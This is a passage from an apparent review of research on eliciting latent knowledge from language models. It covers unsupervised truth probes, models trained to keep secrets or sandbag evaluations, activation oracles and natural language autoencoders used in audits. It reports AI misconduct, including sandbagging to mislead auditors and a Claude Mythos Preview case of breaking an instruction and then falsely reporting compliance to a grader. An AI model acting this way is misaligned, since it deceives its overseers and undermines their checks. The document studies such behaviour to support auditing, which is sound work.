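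These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, because they want a method that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their standard test case also assumes a predictor that reasons with an explicit network of probabilities, which is much tidier than a real language model. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce.

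### Background facts and the case at hand

A model that can give the year the World Health Organization was founded has that year in its weights before anyone asks. The predictor uses one video and one sequence of actions to work out that the diamond was stolen. That conclusion exists only in the hidden states for that input, so even a complete list of everything in the weights would not include it. ELK is mostly about situational knowledge of this kind, while a theory of storage is about background facts.

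Background facts still matter, because the model uses them to reach its conclusions. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the AI corrupts the vault's computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. The predictor can foresee the result only by combining that fact, which is in its weights, with the actions in its input. With a general account, we could check whether a particular fact about transistors is in the weights and when the model uses it, but that would help little here because nobody could look for a fact no one has thought of.

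An account of storage could help more with concepts. A direct translator has to identify what in the predictor corresponds to the word "diamond". Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at each point in space but not where the diamond is. The translation is then easy, since the reporter can search the points for the diamond. They worry more about messy cases, in which the model's concepts correspond to nothing a person would recognise. A model learns its concepts in training and keeps them in its weights, so a theory of how models store concepts might provide the mapping between those concepts and human words that a translator needs.

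Some questions that people cannot check are about facts that a model may have stored. For example, perhaps nobody can check which company released an obscure record, but if the model has the answer, it is a stored fact.

An account of storage alone would not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. A language model's weights hold both what is true and what people commonly believe, and a human simulator uses the knowledge of people's beliefs. We would also have to know which kind of knowledge a given hidden state reflects. A general account would therefore have to explain how the model uses what it stores, both when it recalls single facts and when it draws conclusions. Most experiments on latent knowledge mix questions that test recall with questions that require inference, so it is worth checking which kind the researchers asked in each case.

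### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels lead a reporter to imitate people, one remedy is to train it without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the hidden states that has the logical properties truth should have.

They start from a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts from it. The text $x^+$ gives the answer "Yes" and the text $x^-$ gives the answer "No". The language model processes both, and the researchers take a hidden state from each. From every "Yes" state they subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and they treat the "No" states in the same way. Without this step, a probe could simply detect which word ended the text. They then train a linear probe to turn each state into a probability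 $p$ that the text is true, and they minimise, averaged over all questions,

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The final answer is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which in the first example is 0.85 in favour of "Yes".

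The loss does not determine which answers are true, because a probe that reversed every answer would do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also sketch a way to choose without labels, based on the rule that two statements joined by "and" are true only if both are true.

They tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the data. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Guessing would score 50%, and a probe trained on the correct labels scored 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while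 CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The evidence that CCS still works when a model's own answers get worse therefore comes from one model.

Most of the ten datasets consist of questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive, what a passage is about, or whether one sentence follows from another. The results therefore concern situational knowledge more than stored facts. This suits ELK, but we can't learn much from the results about what the weights contain.

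Kaarel Hänni, writing on the forum LessWrong, treats CCS as one case of a general method in which researchers list the relations a concept should satisfy, then search the model for a feature that satisfies them. He advises anyone using the method to ask whether a more natural feature would satisfy the same relations.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions does so. Take a property that has nothing to do with truth, such as whether a question is more than ten words long, and let $h$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Now consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Its loss is

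$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

for every question. This probe answers "Yes" to long questions and "No" to short ones, and no probe can have a lower loss. Logical consistency between a statement and its negation is therefore not enough to identify truth. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express such a property, or that training would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

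One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at telling whether the reviews were positive. Many of the CCS probes instead told "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

A more realistic version added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt stated that Alice always answers wrongly when a text is about a company, but never gave her opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

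A probe that reports Alice's opinion looks much like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods of this type to have the same trouble, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Representing what many different groups believe should also help a model predict text from the internet. The researchers admit that their probes may be detecting something simpler, such as whether the last word of the text matches the word in Alice's opinion. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was also weaker until they repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

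Few real datasets contain a word as out of place as "Banana", but ordinary changes of wording also affected the results. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally. If the probes were detecting what the model knows, this instruction should have made no difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the "Yes" or "No", and assumes that the next most prominent difference reflects the model's knowledge.

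Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But training them requires someone who knows the correct answers, which is the difficulty CCS was meant to avoid.

### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Labels might still be enough if people provide them for easy questions and the probe also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each of the 96 learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob.

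The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The model's output matches the correct answer on Alice's questions but not on Bob's, so the test shows which of the two a probe learned to predict. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's questions, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe, which they could do without using Bob's questions.

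They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's mistakes and Alice's correct answers a probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}} - A_{\text{Bob}}}$$

The best method, a probe trained on labelled pairs of "Yes" and "No" texts, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's.

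CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. That share fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, easy and hard, even though learning from questions that nobody can label was supposed to be its main advantage. It also depended heavily on wording. On Mistral 7B, the share fell from 67% to zero when the questions came in varied forms. In its favour, CCS rarely switched to reporting the model's output.

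The 12 datasets cover stored facts and situational knowledge. The table gives examples, with the best method's results on the harder test.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Bob's mistake | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Stored fact | Says yes if the city is east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Stored fact | Says yes if it is the region's largest city | Not meaningful |
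| Did this author write this book? | Stored fact | Says yes if the author's first name is right | Not meaningful |
| Is this review positive? | Text in the prompt | Looks for words on a list of positive words | 92% |
| Does this sentence imply or contradict that one? | Text in the prompt | Looks for words such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | Calculation | Accepts sums whose first digit is one too high | 81% |

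The models hardly learned to make Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors, so there was almost no gap to recover. The harder test excluded a fourth set of factual questions, about city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer. Only the hemisphere questions give a clear result for stored facts. The average of 75% mostly reflects judgements about texts and arithmetic, so the study is better evidence about situational knowledge than about stored facts.

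Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's output should not be trusted, without finding the right answer. They recorded the probes' scores at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on each new question departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector may partly be detecting the name "Bob", because it still reached 0.90 on capitals and 0.88 on authors, where the models hardly changed their answers for Bob.

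The truth is probably easier to read in these models than it would be in a deceptive one. Each model learned its mistakes in a short extra round of training that changed the weights only slightly, and the correct answers remained almost as readable with Bob as with Alice. When the extra training could change all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator would go wrong where people do.

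### Correct answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested models only on stored facts. They asked who someone's spouse is, who made a product, who wrote a book and which label released a record, and the prompts did not contain the answers. Using a formal definition of hidden knowledge, they found an average gap of 40% between their probe and the models' outputs.

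Let $K(S)$ be how often a scoring method $S$ ranks a right answer above a wrong one, averaged over all questions. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model gives to words. An internal method $T$ may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if

$$K(T) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} K(S) + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a margin that excludes chance differences. The maximum covers every possible external method, but the researchers could test only three, of which asking the model to check an answer worked best in every setting. A better external method could reduce the gap, so the 40% measures how far the probe is ahead of these three.

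For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers that a model produced were wrong, so the researchers added the right one by hand. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it and had given it a probability below 1%.

This limits how much such a probe can help someone who doesn't know the answer. Normally the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list when it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but only a person who already has the answer can add it. The probe can only choose among the candidates it is given, and for a question that nobody can answer, those may not include the right one.

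The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions. They mostly used facts that the model answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones in cases where the model can tell them apart. They did not test whether the probe would work on a different subject, where no labels exist.

Researchers can find some evidence of a gap without using a probe. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts. By a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, invented historical events were 2.39 times as unexpected as real ones. Yet the model used phrases such as "I do not know" less often for unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than for familiar ones (8.3%). It had learned these phrases as politeness, because the ministers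 in its training texts say them before giving confident answers. The measure uses only word probabilities, so it would count as external in Gekhman and colleagues' terms.

### Whether truth probes carry over

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and then changed the kind of statement, the subject or the model.

High accuracy on the kind of statements a probe was trained on doesn't show that it has found truth, because it may still fail on simple negations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Such a probe would rate "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, perhaps because it detects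 the association between Paris and the French capital and ignores the negation. Probes on middle layers handled negation well.

Probes seem to carry over better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carry over to negated statements on six topics. They carried over on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Size can't be the only cause, because Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the older and larger Llama-2-13B.

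Probes are less reliable when the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, probes generally failed on tasks they were not trained on, and training them on a larger mixture of tasks did not solve this. Probes did transfer among three collections of factual questions. This is encouraging for reading stored facts, but less so for ELK, which needs answers about situations that may resemble nothing in the training data.

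*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on all the paper's kinds of truth and lying together did well on each. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though the two seem opposed, because the probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on. The result shows that a shared direction exists in that model, but not that researchers could find it without examples of the kind of question they care about.

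In the same study, probes trained on only one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another form of deception, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, scored an AUROC of 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its answers would give 0.72, but someone without labels would not know to reverse them.

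The failure on sycophancy matters most for ELK because a sycophantic answer, like a human simulator's, follows what a person believes. The failure seems to come partly from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which have not had this training, than in chat models. A developer who checks a truth probe on a base model would therefore have to check it again after chat training, using labelled examples of sycophancy.

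Newer methods replace the linear probe with a more flexible reader. *Split Personality Training* (2026) lists two, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret hidden states. It proposes instead to train a second persona inside the model and give that persona access to those states. A decoder or a persona can answer in words, as Christiano and colleagues' reporter was supposed to. But if either learns from answers that people supply, it could match all of them and still be a human simulator.

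## Can auditors find knowledge that a model withholds?

Auditors have to decide what to ask before they can use a probe or decoder, and an auditor who suspects that a model is withholding knowledge often doesn't know what to ask. Audits of ordinary models are also hard to evaluate, because nobody has a list of what those models withhold. Researchers therefore train models to keep a particular secret or hide an ability, then test whether auditors can find it.

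### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues based the models' secrets on Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They chose 20 common English nouns and trained a separate copy of the model Gemma 2 9B for each. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the secret word, so each model had to infer its word from the hints.

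To confirm that the Taboo models had learned their secret words, the researchers gave the models' hints to another language model, which guessed correctly in 54.5% of attempts. When asked directly, none of the Taboo models stated its secret word. Good hints don't quite prove that a model represents the word, because it could be repeating hints from its training. The hidden states provide better evidence. The researchers converted these into words using the model's own output step, then took the most probable word that the model had not written in its reply. This method found the secret word in 16.5% of attempts, far more often than chance. Reading features from a sparse autoencoder found it in 12%. The best text-only method that questioned the Taboo models themselves found it in 57.5%.

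An auditor could try a method several times, but this helped less than one might expect. If every attempt had an independent 16.5% chance of success, ten attempts would reveal the word at least once for

$$1 - (1 - 0.165)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

of the models. In fact they did so for only 35%. The method tended to work repeatedly on some words and to fail on all ten prompts for the others.

The group later built a suite of models with three kinds of secret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite and uses it to test its own tool. Some models again play Taboo. Others give advice that fits a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender. A third kind receives an encoded instruction in the prompt and follows it without revealing it. Only the first two kinds withhold stored knowledge, because the third gets its secret from the prompt.

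The auditor in these tests was another language model, which was told in advance what kind of secret to look for. For example, it was told that the Taboo model had a secret word, or that it had to choose between male and female. It had one guess at a word or a gender and five at an instruction. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The tests therefore measured whether the auditor could identify a secret of a known kind, which is much easier than discovering that a secret exists.

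When the auditor asked for the secret directly, text-only methods did best on all three kinds of model. The best of them revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. Reading hidden states also helped, but less. No method did well on Taboo, where the best way of reading internals found 4% of the words. As a control, the researchers read the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This did not help the auditor, so the useful information came from what the models had learned. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could partly decode.

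In an early version of this work, methods that read the models' internals did best on Taboo. The researchers had trained those models only on the game, which left the secret unusually prominent in their hidden states. When they mixed ordinary conversations into the training, the advantage disappeared. The first Taboo study also trained its models only on the game, so its 16.5% is probably too favourable as well.

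These results weaken the case that auditors need interpretability. When a model has learned to conceal one simple thing through brief extra training, and the auditor knows what kind of thing it is, text-only methods work better and use fewer resources. They work because the model can still produce the answer, and they might fail on a model that conceals more thoroughly. Their answers are also hard to check. When pressed to name its secret, a Taboo model often gave a wrong word instead of refusing, and an auditor who didn't already know the secret could not have told that the word was wrong. Hidden states could be useful as a second source, because a word that appears in both the model's text and its hidden states is more credible than a word that appears in just one of them.

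### Looking for models that underperform

The auditors in the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to decide whether each model was hiding anything while the models' builders tried to mislead them. They received five models with their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, science, computer security and noughts and crosses. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test and three were honest. The auditors also had a small model they knew to be honest, for comparison. They spent up to 160 hours of staff time on methods that use text or internals, then up to 80 hours on methods that train the models.

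The table gives the probability that the auditors assigned to each model's being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To win, the auditors had to give both sandbaggers at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think this rule led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, but they would have got three right by calling every model honest.

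Methods based on text caused most of the mistakes. The auditors read transcripts for suspicious errors and tried many system prompts to see whether scores jumped. But honest models also make strange errors, and their scores jumped too, sometimes by more than Cedar's. Yew was in effect a copy of the small model that the auditors used as their honest reference, yet they found its behaviour suspicious because they expected it to be more capable. After the first phase, they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

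Methods that read the models' internals did better, but the auditors did not rely on them. The auditors trained probes to tell a model's hidden states when it played an honest character from its hidden states when it played a dishonest one. These probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. An analysis after the game found that the scores were lower when Cedar received the password that restored its full performance, which suggests that the probes were responding to the sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, however, the probes tended to give higher scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. They also wrongly raised suspicion of Maple, because the auditors had compared its scores with those from too few ordinary conversations. The probes on Oak did not respond properly even when the auditors told Oak to underperform, so the auditors rightly ignored them.

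Training worked best. For each test, the auditors trained a model repeatedly on one correct demonstration by a stronger model, then measured how much the trained model's score rose on the whole test. One demonstration can hardly teach a broad skill, so a large rise suggests that the model already had it. The relearning test for unlearned models relies on similar reasoning. Cedar's score rose above the level that its password unlocked, which convinced the auditors that it was a sandbagger. They ran out of time to train Oak on the security test, the only test where it underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

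But Oak's password raised its score on that test by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point rise can't be due to the end of sandbagging. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the game it had seen, and the rise in that case isn't evidence of what the model knew before.

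Other kinds of training were less useful. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on the sandbaggers. Training on one test and measuring performance on another worked for a model that underperformed broadly, but not for one that underperformed selectively. The honest reference model also improved on other tests.

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train models on correct demonstrations before measuring their abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This training requires a known task and someone who can supply a correct answer, so it would not help with questions that people cannot check. The study is also too small to estimate error rates, with one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. In the trial, the auditors identified one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model.

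### Asking a second model to read the hidden states

An auditor can ask an activation oracle any question about a model's hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues make the oracle by training a copy of that model. The copy's prompt contains placeholders, and software adds hidden states from the original model at those positions. The rest of the prompt is a question about those states, such as what the secret word is.

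The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, judging whether a description of a text was true, and predicting the words before or after the place where the hidden states came from. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 processor-hours for one with 70 billion. None of the hidden states came from models with secrets, so the secret-keeping suite tested whether the method carries over to such models.

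The oracle found 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. It matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret, but not on the instructions, which text-only methods revealed more than 90% of the time. As in the earlier tests, the auditor asked a question that assumed a particular kind of secret. The researchers chose the better of two wordings by testing both on separate data.

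An oracle could also answer correctly without reading any knowledge the model withholds. Hidden states contain much of the text the model has processed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct this text and answer from it, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. An auditor would learn nothing from such an answer that isn't already in the transcript. To rule this out, researchers need questions whose answers are not in the text.

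For this purpose, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite food, sport and four other attributes of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a sentence containing a person's name and asked the oracle for an attribute. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles must have read some information from the weights, but they missed most of it. The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. When a model will answer, asking it is therefore far more effective than reading its hidden states with an oracle.

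A wrong answer from an oracle can look the same as a right one. Nobody trained the oracles to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often guess. A failure to find a concept is also ambiguous, because the concept may be absent or the oracle may be unable to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a hidden state contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor would need to test the oracle on models known to have the concept before treating a failure to find it as evidence that it is absent.

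The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real use. It asks the question with the two options in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The first, the verbaliser $V$, turns a hidden state $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average error

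$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description that omits something important makes the hidden state harder to rebuild, so training should favour descriptions that include it. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in hidden states that the rebuilt versions capture:

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. The share is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. Between 20% and 40% of the variation is therefore missing from the descriptions, and a withheld fact could be in the missing part, especially if it has only a small effect on the hidden state.

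The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser could have developed a private code with the reconstructor. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, then limited how far the verbaliser could drift from them. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

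The researchers then tested the autoencoders on cases where they knew what a hidden state should contain, such as when the text revealed a user's gender or occupation. Performance on all five tests improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. As the researchers note, a language model with access to the original text would probably score high on all five. The tests therefore show that the descriptions carry information, but not that they reveal anything an auditor couldn't learn from the transcript.

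### Invented details

Some claims in the descriptions are plainly false. For example, the autoencoder wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject, and claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several points in a text were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and distrust single details.

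That works less well for an auditor who needs a particular secret. The theme of a Taboo model's hidden states might be "metals", while the auditor needs to know whether the word is "gold" or "silver". If the descriptions get themes right but details wrong, they would narrow the search without identifying the word.

The researchers could identify the false claims because they had the text. They would have no text to check if the description were that a model suspects it is being tested. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines what happens when training starts from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. The paper calls even these descriptions implausible rather than false, because nobody has a correct account of the underlying computation to compare them with.

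Editing a description and observing the effect on the model gives some independent evidence of whether the description is accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, the descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese", rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between them to the model's hidden state. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, so the rabbit in the description corresponded at least roughly to something the model used. An auditor could test an important claim in the same way before relying on it, if the claim predicts a change in behaviour.

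### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic used the autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases in which the autoencoders helped explain behaviour that was already puzzling the auditors.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's hidden states repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, well before the model began its reply. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they traced the problem to foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

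In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only when the model wrote the answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how individual features influence the output, supported the finding that the model had relied on its own earlier result.

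The Mythos Preview case is closer to withheld knowledge. The model had instructions to complete a programming task without macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's output mentioned no such purpose.

The team also used the autoencoders to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested without saying so. It took 50 random points from the model's replies in each transcript and marked the transcript as suspicious if the description of even one mentioned a test. Such a rule is sensitive to small errors. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test for no reason, and these errors were independent, the rule would mark

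$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of ordinary transcripts. In a control group of 50 ordinary programming sessions, it marked only two, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was higher on real tests and fell when the researchers made a test more realistic, even though the model almost never mentioned its suspicion in these transcripts. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, although nobody can observe the suspicion itself to check.

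All of this comes from Anthropic researchers studying their own method on their company's models. They also gave the autoencoders to automated auditors investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These auditors found the root cause of the misbehavior more often than auditors with other tools, even without access to the training data that had caused it.

### Knowledge that no prompt calls up

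In the Anthropic cases, the auditors read the hidden states that the model computed while writing a reply that depended on the knowledge. If a model stores a fact but isn't using it, the fact may have no effect on those hidden states, and then no method of reading them could find it.

Suppose that one model stores the year in which the World Health Organization was founded and another does not, but they are otherwise alike. Let $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\theta'}(x)$ be the hidden states that the two models compute for a prompt $x$, and let $A$ be the set of prompts an auditor tries. Then for any reader $R$, whether a probe, an oracle or an autoencoder,

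$$h_\theta(x) = h_{\theta'}(x) \ \text{for every } x \in A \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(h_\theta(x)) = R(h_{\theta'}(x)) \ \text{for every } x \in A$$

If the prompts in $A$ are all about cooking, the two models may compute the same hidden states, and then no reader could identify which model has the year. The auditor would need a prompt that makes the model look up the organisation.

A secret that shapes every reply is much easier to find. A model that adapts its advice to a user's gender has to represent the gender, or something closely related to it, whenever it gives such advice, so an auditor has a chance of finding it with almost any everyday question. The Taboo models were similar while they gave hints, but less so when the auditor demanded the secret word, because a model can refuse without representing the word. The researchers who built the suite found the word in the hidden states of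 only some refusals. Asking directly about a secret may therefore be a poor way to make it readable.

The two sandbagging models differed in a similar way. Probes and training on other tests both gave signs of sandbagging in Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but missed it in Oak, which underperformed on one. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the probes on Oak were faulty.

A name alone may be enough to make a model look up a fact about a person or organisation, as it was in the Google DeepMind study of athletes. A model trained to deny knowing the founding year of the World Health Organization might therefore still add the year to its hidden state when it reads the name, unless the training also blocked the lookup. The auditor would have to think of the organisation first. In the test with invented people, the researchers supplied the right name every time, and the oracles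 still missed most of the facts.

In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues partly escaped this limit by comparing two versions of a model. They trained six models on risky advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They then gave each model and its original version the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The oracle described the difference between the two sets of hidden states, and an automated auditor used the descriptions while questioning both models. The auditor scored 2 out of 5 on average, enough to identify the subject of the extra training. An earlier method of interpreting the differences did equally well, and text-only auditing did only slightly worse.

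Extra training can therefore leave traces even in unrelated replies. The experiment identified a broad subject shared by thousands of training examples, and a single fact would probably leave a much fainter trace. The method also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the knowledge. A developer usually has one for knowledge added late in training. For a fact learned in the main training, among billions of other sentences, the developer would need a checkpoint saved just before the model learned it. The difference between that checkpoint and the final model would also include everything else the model learned after it.

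## How close is research to a general account of stored knowledge?

Methods that read hidden states can find only the knowledge a model is using, so an account of the rest has to start from the weights or the training that produced them. Several research groups have started there, and each supplies one or two of the five parts of a general account: kinds of knowledge, location and copies, use, absence, and validity for other models. They have made the least progress on absence.

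### How much a model can hold

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information fits into a model's weights. They again used invented biographies, this time of up to 20 million people. Because they drew the attributes at random, they could calculate how much information a biography contains. A birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so it contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun add about 32 bits, for a total of about 48 bits per person, excluding the name.

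They trained models of many sizes on such data and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Once every fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models held about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. At that rate, one person's attributes take up the equivalent of 24 parameters. The largest dataset contained roughly a billion bits, enough to fill a model of about 500 million parameters, so applying the figure to larger models is an extrapolation.

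The figure also depends on training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. At the same 100 appearances, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

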